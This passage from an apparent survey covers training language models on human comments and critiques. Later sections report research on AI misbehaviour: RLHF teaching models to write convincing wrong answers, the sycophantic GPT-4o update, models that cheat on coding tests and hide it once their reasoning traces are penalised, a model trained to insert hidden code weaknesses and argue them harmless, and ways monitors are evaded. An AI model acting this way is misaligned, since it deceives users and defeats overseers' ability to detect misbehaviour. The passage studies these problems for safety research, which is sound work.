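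After training on the corrected summaries, GPT-3 wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones in 31.3% of comparisons, versus 27.3% after training on the uncorrected summaries and 28.9% after training on summaries the annotators had written. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the advantage over training on the annotators' summaries could be chance. Some of the benefit may also have come from rewriting rather than from the comments, because people preferred revisions made without a comment to the originals 59% of the time. This rose to 64% with a comment and to 69% when the model also selected the revision.

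Collecting the data and evaluating the results cost $40,000. Current models probably follow comments much better than GPT-3 did, and a developer can easily check this by having someone compare a sample of revisions with the comments.

### Ten annotators and a month of corrections

Joshi, Kalyanaraman and colleagues at Amazon Web Services and two universities collected three kinds of feedback on faulty reasoning for *Improving Multi-Hop Reasoning in LLMs by Learning from Rich Human Feedback* (2024). In one example, a model wrote that Robin Williams, who voiced the Genie in Disney's *Aladdin*, was still alive. The annotator edited the answer to say that he died in 2014, chose "factual error" from a list, and wrote that the mistake was in step 2. Before judging an answer, annotators broke the question into simpler ones, a task the researchers added after it improved the rest of the work in a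 pilot.

Ten annotators worked for close to a month on 1,565 answers to general-knowledge questions and 796 answers on whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Missing facts were the most common flaw, affecting 50% of the general-knowledge answers and 46% of the sports answers, while factual errors affected 28% and 38%. An editing box works well for missing facts because the annotator can add them directly.

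The researchers used the feedback to train Llama 2, a model from Meta, and tested it on about 200 new questions of each type.

| Method | General knowledge | Sport |
|---|---|---|
| No training, four worked examples in the prompt | 60.4% | 59.7% |
| Learn to write the correct answer, and to classify and describe errors | 60.8% | 74.7% |
| Same training, then a vote among several answers that gives less weight to those the model thinks are wrong | 57.9% | 68.2% |
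| Learn to name the error in an answer and then correct it | 55.5% | 75.8% |

Training helped a lot with sport and not at all with general knowledge. One likely reason is that the sports questions keep testing the same facts, such as which sport a term belongs to, whereas a correction about Robin Williams doesn't help with the next general-knowledge question. Some of the improvement in sport may also have come from practice with the format, since the untrained model had seen only four examples.

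The written descriptions didn't measurably improve accuracy. When Joshi and colleagues removed them from training but kept the corrected answers, accuracy fell from 61.6% to 61.1% on general knowledge and rose from 75.5% to 79.5% on sport. The rise on sport amounts to only about eight questions, so it doesn't show that descriptions do harm. A corrected answer already contains most of what the description explains, and the study didn't test descriptions without corrections.

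Joshi and colleagues also report that training raised the model's accuracy at judging whether an answer contained an error, from 21.8% to 89.5%. But 85.7% of the test answers were faulty, so a model that flagged every answer as faulty would have scored almost as well. The trained model flagged every faulty answer and 71% of the correct ones. At those rates, if only 5% of answers were faulty, about 7% of its flags would be right.

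### Keeping the comment in the input

A second method trains the model to produce the corrected answer from both the question and the comment, so it can learn how a particular objection leads to a particular change. This is useful practice for a model whose users will object to its answers. But someone asking about the tile floor for the first time sends no comment, and the model needs to get that answer right too.

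*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) borrows an idea from image generators, which learn from captioned pictures and can then draw things that no caption in their training described. A language model can similarly learn from answers paired with comments, first from a stored collection and then from its own new answers. The faulty tile solution can be used without correction, as an example of an answer that gets the comment "confuses lengths with areas". Once the model has learned which kinds of answer get which kinds of comment, the developer can ask it for an answer that would get the comment "correct, with every unit converted properly".

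*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model teach itself to manage without the comment. Call the original question *x*₀, and the question together with the first answer and the comment *x*₁. The model reads *x*₁ and writes a revision, *y*₁. Training then adjusts the model to raise the average value of

[π(*y*₁ | *x*₀) / π_ref(*y*₁ | *x*₁)] × *A*(*x*₀, *y*₁).

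The numerator is the probability that the model would write this revision given only the question. The denominator is a reference probability of writing it given the comment as well, and dividing by it keeps revisions that the comment made very likely from counting too heavily. *A* is positive if the revision answers the original question better than expected and negative if it answers it worse. Raising the average therefore makes the model more likely to write good revisions without a comment and less likely to write bad ones.

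The advantage is that the model has more good answers to learn from. If it solves the tile problem in 10 of 100 attempts alone and in 60 of 100 after reading a comment, it has six times as many correct solutions for training. The method can also train the model on poor revisions, which Scheurer and colleagues threw away.

Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained on whole comments may learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong. If every comment in the training data is justified, the data contain no examples of a model correctly keeping its answer. A developer could add some mistaken comments, with the original answer as the target, which would teach the model that it sometimes has to check whether a comment is right.

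### Rewarding critiques that match a person's

Developers can also use comments to train the model that grades answers. Some reward models compare two answers by writing a critique of both and then naming the better one. Developers usually reward these models for naming the answer that people preferred, but with only two choices, a model can often pick that answer for a bad reason.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models often chose the better of two answers for reasons that didn't match a human reviewer's. In one case, a model chose the better of two answers about the French Revolution because of its structure and described both as factually correct, but the human reviewer had rejected the other answer for its historical errors. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique failed to match the human one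 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model built for grading. These rates may be too high, because a valid criticism that the human reviewer didn't make counts as a mismatch.

The researchers changed the reward to require a good reason as well:

- −1 if the output isn't in the required format
- 0 if the model chooses the wrong answer
- 1 if it chooses the right answer but its critique doesn't match the human one
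- 1 + λ if it chooses the right answer and its critique matches, where λ is a bonus of at most 1.

To decide whether a generated critique matches the human's, another model extracts the main points of each and calculates an F1 score from the share of the human's points that the critique contains and the share of the critique's points that the human also made. The critique earns the bonus if F1 is above 0.5. If the human made two main points, a critique that makes both and one other scores 0.80, while one that makes both among twenty scores 0.18. Both critiques would get full marks if the reward counted only how many of the human's points they contained, and Wang and colleagues report that models tended to exploit that version.

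In this check, on 49 critiques that the researchers had labeled, GPT-5 mini was right 86% of the time when it compared main points with the human critique, but only 49% when it judged the critique without it.

People had written critiques for only some of the 164,000 training comparisons. Giving the bonus on just those comparisons did worse than giving no bonus. The researchers instead used the comparisons with human critiques to train another model to predict the reward. They used this model on the rest and kept updating it as the grader's critiques changed.

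The bonus raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model across seven test sets from 61.58% to 63.44%, a gain of 1.9 points. The paper gives the second average as 64.81%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.44%. The benefit was larger in some practical uses. When each grader chose the best of eight solutions to programming problems, the grader trained with the bonus reached 86.0%, compared with 75.0% for the one trained without it. The difference was smaller on mathematics, at 67.6% compared with 66.0%.

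This reward also trains the grader to overlook what its reviewers overlook. If the grader finds a serious flaw that a reviewer missed, reporting it lowers the grader's F1 score, and the grader may lose its bonus.

### New comments as the model changes

Comments go out of date during training because they describe mistakes that the model may no longer make. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied a method that collects new comments at intervals. In their experiments, a language model acted as the expert who wrote the comments, and no person reviewed the answers. The results therefore show what detailed and fairly consistent comments can do, but not what human reviewers would achieve.

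In one task, a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 commented on them as the expert. In a second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for research proposals, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. A copy of the weaker model did the routine grading. The weaker model trained on the grader's scores, the expert commented on some of the new answers, and the researchers used those comments to improve the grader before training continued.

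They first measured how much each model improved if the expert scored every answer, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgments. This table gives the share of that improvement that cheaper methods achieved:

| How the grader learned | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert comments | 8% | 39% |
| Grading instructions based on the comments, added to its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
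| Training on the comments | About 80%, with 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The written comments mattered. When the researchers trained the story grader on the expert's scores alone, the writing model learned to exploit it within 200 training steps in every round. With the same number of stories, training on comments alone worked as well as training on comments and scores together. Joshi and colleagues found no benefit from written descriptions, but their model already had a corrected answer to learn from. A grader has no corrected answer, so the comment is its main evidence of why one story is better than another.

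Even with a twentieth as many judgments, the stories would require roughly 7,500 comments, which would take people 1,250 hours at ten minutes each. People could spend those hours on the answers that were hardest for the grader, but choosing such answers worked no better than choosing at random when Ye and Benton tried it with grading instructions in the prompt. They ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks.

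### Storing corrections instead of retraining

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and keep the comments in a searchable store. Each entry holds the question, the faulty step, the comment and the correction. When a new question arrives, the system finds similar entries and adds them to the prompt. Even a single correction can help the next user, and the developer can delete a comment that turns out to be wrong.

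Tayal and colleagues describe three kinds of store: one for records of what happened, one for general rules drawn from those records, and one for reusable skills, such as pieces of working code. Reflexion, a 2023 system, saved a model's written reflections on its failed attempts and solved 91% of the problems in a standard programming test. Because the reflections came from the model, the result is only indirect evidence about storing comments from people.

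Finding the right entry is the difficult part. Suppose the store contains the comment "Dividing by 12 is wrong" for the tile problem. The next user asks how many square feet of carpet a room needs. The same mistake is possible here, but the question shares few words with the tile problem. Another user asks how many feet of baseboard to buy for the tiled bathroom. That question looks very similar to the tile problem, but dividing inches by 12 is correct for it, so the stored comment could introduce an error. A comment such as "Divide by 12 for lengths and by 144 for areas" is safe in both cases.

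Tayal and colleagues list other risks. The system repeats the mistake in a bad entry every time it retrieves that entry, old entries can become false, and an attacker can plant misleading ones. The system also has to choose among more entries as the store grows. A store is still easier to correct than a trained model for a drug warning that may change next year.

### Correcting what the model relies on

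All of these methods rely on what a model writes, and a model can write a sound explanation while its answer depends on something else. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a way to correct that dependence directly. For each training example, a person marks any inputs the model should not rely on, and training penalizes the model if small changes to those inputs would change its output. The penalty is based on the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes. The gradient is calculated from the model itself, so it accurately shows how the model responds to small changes.

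For one example, the quantity that training reduces is

−Σₖ *y*ₖ ln *ŷ*ₖ + λ₁ Σⱼ (*A*ⱼ × ∂/∂*x*ⱼ Σₖ ln *ŷ*ₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first term, the cross-entropy loss used for step labels, penalizes wrong answers. In it, *y*ₖ is 1 for the correct outcome and 0 for the others, and *ŷ*ₖ is the probability the model gives to outcome *k*. The second term penalizes wrong reasons. Its derivative is the gradient for input *j*, and *A*ⱼ is 1 if the person marked that input and 0 otherwise, so only marked inputs count. The third term penalizes large values of the model's weights, θ. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms contribute to the loss.

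Suppose a simple model decides on loans from two inputs, income and postcode, and both equal 1 for a certain applicant. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get *z*. Its probability of approval is *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). The correct decision is to approve, and a reviewer has marked postcode as an input the model should ignore. One version of the model has weights of 1 for income and 2 for postcode, and another has 3 and 0. For both, *z* is 3 and *p* is 0.953, so nobody could tell from this decision alone which version made it.

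With two outcomes, the gradient for an input is its weight times (1 − 2*p*). For the postcode in the first version, that is 2 × −0.905 = −1.81, and its square is 3.28. With λ₁ at 0.01 and λ₂ at 0.0001, the terms are:

| Term | Weights 1 and 2 | Weights 3 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.0486 | 0.0486 |
| Wrong reasons | 0.0328 | 0 |
| Large weights | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
| Total | 0.0819 | 0.0495 |

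Training favors the version that ignores the postcode. Without the second term, training would slightly favor the other version, because that version has smaller weights. A weakness of the penalty is that it disappears when the model is exactly undecided, with *p* at 0.5, because the gradient is then zero however much the model relies on the postcode.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits with a gray patch in one corner. The shade of the patch depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures, and a network trained in the usual way got only 55% of the test pictures right. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level as for pictures without patches. In a simpler test with colored squares, marking about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, made the network switch from one rule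 to another. Fifty were enough if every batch of training data included some of them.

Developers normally choose a setting like λ₁ by measuring accuracy on examples held back from training, but those examples may contain the same misleading clue. Ross and colleagues recommend setting λ₁ so that the first two terms are roughly equal. If λ₁ is much too large, the network does no better than guessing.

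People can use a mark only to show that an input should not matter. Ross and colleagues describe an earlier model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in patients with pneumonia, because hospitals had given those patients better care. A doctor would want the model to treat asthma as a sign of higher risk, but marking it as irrelevant would only make the model ignore it. The researchers suggest adding a way to mark whether an input should raise or lower the prediction.

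If nobody knows which inputs to mark, the method can produce several networks for an expert to choose from. The researchers train one network, penalize the next for relying on the same inputs, and repeat. With the digits, the second network already didn't rely on the patches.

None of these experiments used a language model. The networks had two small hidden layers, and the one that read text received a list of word weights, not sentences. Ross and colleagues note that the method is harder to use when single inputs mean nothing to a person, and a language model turns each word into hundreds of such numbers. A reviewer could still mark whole words, such as an applicant's name in a job application. Marking a long reasoning trace would be harder, because the name may affect the model's answer through many sentences that never mention it. The method is still attractive because the reviewer only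 has to say what should not influence the model. The gradient measures what does influence it, so the reviewer doesn't have to judge which sentences mattered, which Levy and colleagues' readers could barely do.

### When the comment says only "wrong, try again"

If comments help, a simple automatic one might be enough. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on GSM8K. Although the title refers to human feedback, all of the feedback came from software, which sent the same message after every wrong answer, that the answer was incorrect or in the wrong form and that the model should reflect and try again.

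The researchers tried three ways of rewarding a conversation that ended in the right answer. The first rewarded every response, including the wrong ones, and the second rewarded only the last response. The third also rewarded every response, but the reward shrank as the model needed more attempts. If the right answer came on attempt *t*, the reward was 1 / log₂(*t* + 1), which is 1 for the first attempt, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. For comparison, they also trained the model with the usual one attempt per problem.

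When the models had up to eight attempts and saw the message after each failure, those trained on conversations had no clear advantage over those trained on single attempts. They did worse when they had to answer without the message, although the third reward made the difference smaller. Training that allows further attempts puts less pressure on a model to get the first answer right.

An earlier study had reached the opposite conclusion, but Liu, Song and colleagues say its tests were not equivalent because it tested its conversation-trained model over several turns and the other model on separate attempts. In their own tests, they switched off randomness, which normally makes a model repeat the same answer, so their eight separate attempts may have amounted to one. They also used one small model and one set of easy problems.

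The result fits the content of the message. "Wrong" rules out 600 as the area of the floor, but the model still has to search four steps for the mistake. "Step 4 is wrong" leaves one step to search, and "that is an area" explains what to change. The model had all the facts it needed from the start of each problem, so the message supplied no missing ones. A comment that does supply a missing fact, such as "the patient also takes warfarin", is just as short but could change the answer completely.

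The experiment didn't test more specific comments, so it can't show how specific comments need to be. A sensible minimum is for a comment to give the model information it couldn't have worked out from the fact that it failed. By that standard, naming the step may be enough for an arithmetic slip, but the comment should explain the error if the model misunderstood something, or supply the missing fact if it didn't know one.

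### Comparing the methods

The studies used different tasks and models, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. The studies do show what reviewers have to do for each method and what happens when a comment is wrong.

| Method | Reviewer's work | Data in the studies | Effect of a wrong comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise and retrain | A comment on each answer, and ideally a check of the revision | 5,000 comments | The model learns a bad revision unless someone rejects it |
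| Train on corrected answers | A full correction, the slowest to write | 796 and 1,565 answers | The model learns the mistake directly |
| Keep the comment in the input | A comment on each answer | Large sets of answers with comments | The model may learn to obey wrong comments |
| Reward matching critiques | A choice between two answers, with reasons | 164,000 comparisons, some with human critiques | The grader learns to repeat the error or omission |
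| Train a grader in rounds | Detailed comments throughout training | Several thousand comments or more, all from a model | The grader passes the error on to every answer it scores |
| Store and retrieve | One reusable correction per mistake | Can start with one | The error recurs when retrieved, until someone deletes it |
| Mark irrelevant inputs | A mark on each misleading input | From 50 examples in a simple test | The model learns to ignore something useful |

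A few dozen corrections are too few to train on, so the obvious choice is a store, where each entry may help immediately. With a thousand or more, training on corrected answers becomes realistic if the same kinds of mistake recur, as they did with sport. Training a grader makes sense when experts can judge answers but can't write better ones in a reasonable time.

Wrong comments are hardest to remove after training, because there is no longer a single entry to delete. Checking comments before training takes less work. If 5% of 5,000 comments are wrong, 250 could produce bad training examples, and a model that follows comments more faithfully will turn more of them into bad revisions. Comments from users need more checking than comments from paid reviewers, because many apply only to one person or are mistaken. A developer who saves the original answer and comment with each revision can at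 least find the affected examples later and retrain without them.

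## When training on reviewers' judgments makes the reasoning less reliable

A model trained on reviewers' judgments learns to produce what they approve of, which isn't always better reasoning. It may learn to write wrong answers that convince reviewers. If people or automatic graders also judge its reasoning trace, it may learn to leave out whatever they mark down without changing its behavior. More careful reviewing helps against convincing errors, but stricter grading of traces can make the omissions worse.

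### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a reward model predicts people will rate highly. OpenAI trained CriticGPT in much the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this training affects the people who check the answers. In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a small model wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to check each program. Neither group knew whether the model's work came from before or after RLHF.

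For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
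| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. With the first reward model, readers did worse than chance. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so neither group was making less effort.

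The reading model had always invented evidence, but after RLHF it invented more persuasive evidence, such as statistics. Its arguments for wrong answers also became more consistent. Before RLHF, it sometimes began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other, which readers noticed. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching, so the students relied on testing them. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

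The programming result is less direct evidence about human feedback, because the training used no human verdicts. It rewarded programs for passing the two easiest official tests, which stood in for people who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. The verdicts from these two tests correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and their remaining errors misled people far less often, so the problem lay mainly in what the training rewarded.

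The models had 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones, and the reviewers had little time and could only accept or reject. Wen and colleagues leave open whether more detailed feedback would be more reliable. A reviewer who has to name a faulty step reads more closely, but can still miss an invented statistic unless they look it up.

### An update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

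The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A thumbs up can mean that an answer was accurate or only that the user agreed with it. Someone who is sure that the tiled floor covers 600 square feet may give a thumbs up to an answer of 600 and a thumbs down to an answer of 50.

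The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user data. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over behavior problems even when the test results are good. Its account doesn't separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes, so it is weaker evidence about cause than a controlled experiment, but it concerns a widely used product.

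Later experiments suggest that the result depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) summarizes several of them. FAR.AI, a research organization, used pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. Reviewers preferred the deceptive answer unless they detected the deception, and they had help from a detector that read the model's internal activity. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies, models trained by reinforcement learning learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught over 80%, when training strongly penalized drifting from an honest starting model, or when the training method used only stored answers.

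### Why grading a trace can hide what a model does

Suppose a model begins its trace on the tile problem with "I remember this one, the answer is 50", then writes four tidy steps. A grader who wants real derivations marks the trace down for that sentence. Training can then lead the model to derive the answer, or to leave the sentence out and still recall 50. The grader sees the same trace either way and gives it the same reward.

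Suppose a coding model gets 1 point whenever its program passes a set of tests. Honest work passes 40% of the time, while cheating, such as changing the tests, always passes. A grader reads the model's reasoning trace but not its code, and subtracts 1 point if the trace mentions cheating.

| What the model does | Average reward, trace not graded | Average reward, trace graded |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
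| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 1 |

Grading the trace removes the incentive to cheat openly, but silent cheating still gets a higher average reward than honest work. If the grader also inspects the code and catches a share *d* of silent cheating, the average reward for silent cheating falls to 1 − *d*, and honest work gets a higher average reward only if *d* is above 0.6.

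OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports a similar experiment. The company's models had often stated plainly in their traces that they were going to cheat on coding tasks, and GPT-4o, acting as a monitor, caught far more cheating when it could read the traces as well as the actions. The researchers then lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged a trace. The model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one example, a model trained without the penalty planned in its trace to skip every test, while a model trained with the penalty wrote about how a counter in the program should behave, then removed the check that the program was failing.

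During this training, the monitor saw only the traces. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a comment by Josh Levy, who argues that this made hiding the easiest response, and that a monitor with access to the actions might have made honest work easier than concealment. The essay also covers an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to insert hidden weaknesses in code. When a monitor checked only the model's output, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler weaknesses. When a monitor checked its reasoning, the model learned to argue that the weaknesses were harmless. When researchers used both monitors, reasoning no longer helped the model succeed undetected. This is encouraging for using several checks at once, but it is only one experiment, and a model trained for longer might still find a way around both monitors.

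### Traces that graders saw by accident

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that graders had seen reasoning traces they weren't supposed to see. Training on those graders' judgments may have taught the models to omit from their traces what reviewers are looking for.

Anthropic reported its error in April, in the *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, the reward function had access to the trace in about 8% of training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task), and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood also says that an earlier fault exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's traces, and that Opus 4's traces were exposed because Anthropic hadn't decided whether it wanted to avoid this.

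A grader's access to reasoning traces during training doesn't prove that the traces became less reliable, since the grader may ignore them. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of test transcripts, tools for reading Mythos Preview's internal activity found that the model suspected a test without saying so in its trace. But nothing published shows that the grader's access caused these omissions.

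Redwood Research thinks a few hours of checking would have caught the error that affected 8% of episodes. Inspecting exactly what the grader received in 100 random episodes would have left a 0.92¹⁰⁰ chance of missing it, or about 1 in 4,000. The earlier fault affected fewer than 1 episode in 10,000, so the same inspection would have missed it at least 99% of the time. For rare faults, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes.

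OpenAI's disclosure followed in May. It surprised some outsiders because Redwood Research's post about Anthropic had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI shared a draft with Redwood Research, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the review, an automatic scan of past training found that graders had been able to read traces while scoring several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability, which is how well someone reading the traces can detect misbehavior.

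OpenAI's main evidence was that access to the trace made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and that the models' results on a test of monitorability stayed about the same through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no change in the results, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research accepts that this evidence rules out a large, obvious effect, and says it removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. But the evidence could miss a small, specific effect. Two graders that can't see the trace might disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions are worded differently, so a 1% effect from seeing the trace would not stand out. Or suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader lowered its reward only in those cases. They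 would make up 0.1% of 1.5% of attempts, or 15 in every million (the review gives ten times as many, apparently a slip). The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without any change in its monitorability score.

Whether so few attempts would be enough depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret. OpenAI ran experiments in which graders deliberately penalized traces, and nearly all of these affected more attempts than the training of any released model did. The traces didn't change in the ways the researchers measured, such as becoming more confident, but the experiments didn't measure whether a model stops mentioning rare bad intentions. Redwood Research puts the chance of that at about 3%. Even then, it expects the trace would still usually reveal an attempt to do something harmful, though early evidence that the model had a bad goal would be lost.

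### Whether anyone should grade a trace

The strictest position is never to train on the reasoning trace. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) argues for training only on the final output, and never on the method that produced it or on any technique for inspecting that method. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

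The best argument for the rule is that a check is more useful if nobody has trained the model to pass it. Matt MacDermott illustrates this with invented numbers, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* repeats. Suppose 10 of every 100 trained models are trustworthy, and a test passes 9 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90. A developer who discards every model that fails is left with 18, half of them trustworthy. If the developer instead rewards models for passing, and the test is easy to fool, nearly all 100 pass but still only about 10 are trustworthy.

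Neel Nanda replies that all training rewards some imperfect sign of good behavior, so experiments are needed to find out which signs are safe to use. The essay leans towards training on some checks and keeping others for evaluation. Bronson Schoen answers that if developers train on the deepest check they have, they may have no way left to tell that the model has learned to fool it.

A second objection is that traces can change even when developers follow the rule. Redwood Research notes that training on outputs can also change how a model writes its traces, and that a model trained on text from earlier models may omit the same things they did. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote its post on Anthropic, guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning in their traces than OpenAI's do. He thinks this is mainly because Anthropic's models don't separate the trace sharply from the answer,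 so training pressure on one also affects the other. Redwood Research considers it a mistake to focus too much on accidental grading when these other effects may be larger. These effects don't make direct grading any safer, but developers who follow the rule still have to test their traces.

Another position is to shape traces only by imitation. The model learns to produce text similar to examples of good reasoning, and the new traces it writes aren't scored. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" does roughly this. In its first stage, a model learns from traces in which a copy of it reasoned about written safety rules, and in the original version the grader in the later reinforcement learning didn't see the traces. The case for imitation is that it doesn't reward the model for finding wording that gets past a grader. People can also supply the examples, such as a solution to the tile problem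 that includes a check on whether 600 square feet is plausible for a bathroom. In a comment on Redwood Research's review, a reader objected that imitation may still teach a model that traces should look nice, so that it leaves out bad intentions it would otherwise have written down. The essay considers this method probably fine but concedes that its own arguments are vague.

A third group would grade traces for legibility but not for content. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomasz Korbak warns that long reinforcement learning runs may make traces drift away from readable English, and says that models already use some words in odd ways. A grader could penalize that drift regardless of the trace's content. The sentence "I'll change the test so that it passes" is legible, so this grading would give a model no incentive to hide it.

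It is hard to judge a trace's clarity separately from its content. A reader may find a confident trace clearer than one full of doubts and corrections, and reward the model for leaving the doubts out. Rules about form can also remove content. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to reach right answers with shorter traces. On a set of science questions, a model judge's rating of how complete and understandable the traces were fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, though the reward did not depend on what the traces said. To check whether a legibility grader is judging content, a developer could give it pairs of equally clear traces, one of which admits to a shortcut, and see whether the admission lowers the score.

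Anwar and colleagues propose a different approach, which rewards traces for being informative about the answer and needs no reviewer's verdict. The model writes several traces and answers for one question, and the reward for each pair is

[ln π(*o* | *x*, *z*) − ln(average of π(*o* | *x*, *z*ₖ))] / length of *o*,

where *x* is the question, *z* the trace, *o* the answer that followed it, and π the probability the model gives to that answer. The average is over all the traces for the question, *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on. Suppose one trace for the tile problem divides by 12 and another by 144. After the first, the model answers "600" with probability 0.9, and after the second with probability 0.1, so the average is 0.5. Counting "600" as one unit of length, the first trace earns ln 0.9 − ln 0.5 = 0.59. If both traces said only "now convert to feet" and left the probability at 0.5, they would earn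 nothing. The trace that divides by 12 earns its reward although the answer is wrong, because it shows a reader where 600 came from.

A penalty discourages the model from changing which answers follow a given trace, so that it can't easily develop a private code. The researchers tried the method on a small model they had trained to cheat on programming tests and evade a monitor that read its traces. Cheating fell from 86% of solutions to 27%, and the share of cheats that the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. About 17% of all solutions were still cheats that the monitor missed. The method is new, and as Anwar and colleagues say, no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its traces.

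### Solutions for readers and private reasoning

Most of the human feedback in the studies of step labels and comments was on text written for readers. DeepSeekMath-V2's experts graded finished proofs, and PRM800K's labelers marked solutions from a model that wrote no separate trace. With a current reasoning model, a developer can have people mark the solution step by step and keep the trace out of the reward. A solution is supposed to satisfy a critical reader, so training the model to write one that does is a legitimate use of feedback. The model can still learn to write convincing errors, as Wen and colleagues found, but the trace can still be checked separately.

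If the tile solution is flawless but the trace contains "I remember this one", a reviewer who reads both should report the remark. Under the strictest position, the developer must not lower the reward for that trace, but can replace the problem with an unpublished one. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers fixed bugs in their training tasks after traces showed that a model was exploiting them. All of the positions allow this use of feedback, but they differ on what may be used in training.

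| Position | What people's feedback may train | What it may not train |
|---|---|---|
| Never train on the trace | Answers, solutions and explanations written for the reader | Anything in the trace |
| Imitation only | The same, plus traces that people wrote or chose as examples | Rewards for new traces |
| Legibility only | Text for the reader, plus ratings of how readable a trace is | Verdicts on whether the trace is right or honest |
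| Reward informative traces | Text for the reader; people's verdicts on traces serve only to test the result | Rewards for traces based on those verdicts |

All four therefore rule out using a process reward model to reward correct steps in a private trace, even if careful experts provided the reward model's labels. Using one to choose among finished solutions doesn't train the model, so it is still allowed unless the developer then trains on the chosen traces.

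If a chat app displays the raw reasoning trace, a user may click thumbs down because of something in the trace, and a developer who trains on such clicks is unintentionally grading traces. In 2025, OpenAI advised having a separate model write a summary for users. Users can then criticize the summary freely, and the developer can use their criticism to improve the summarizer.

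## Using the feedback in evaluation and checking that it helped

Once someone reports a flaw, the developer can turn it into a test and run that test on every later version of the model. The test is useful even if nobody trains on the report, and if the developer does, it shows whether the training worked.

### From a complaint to a test

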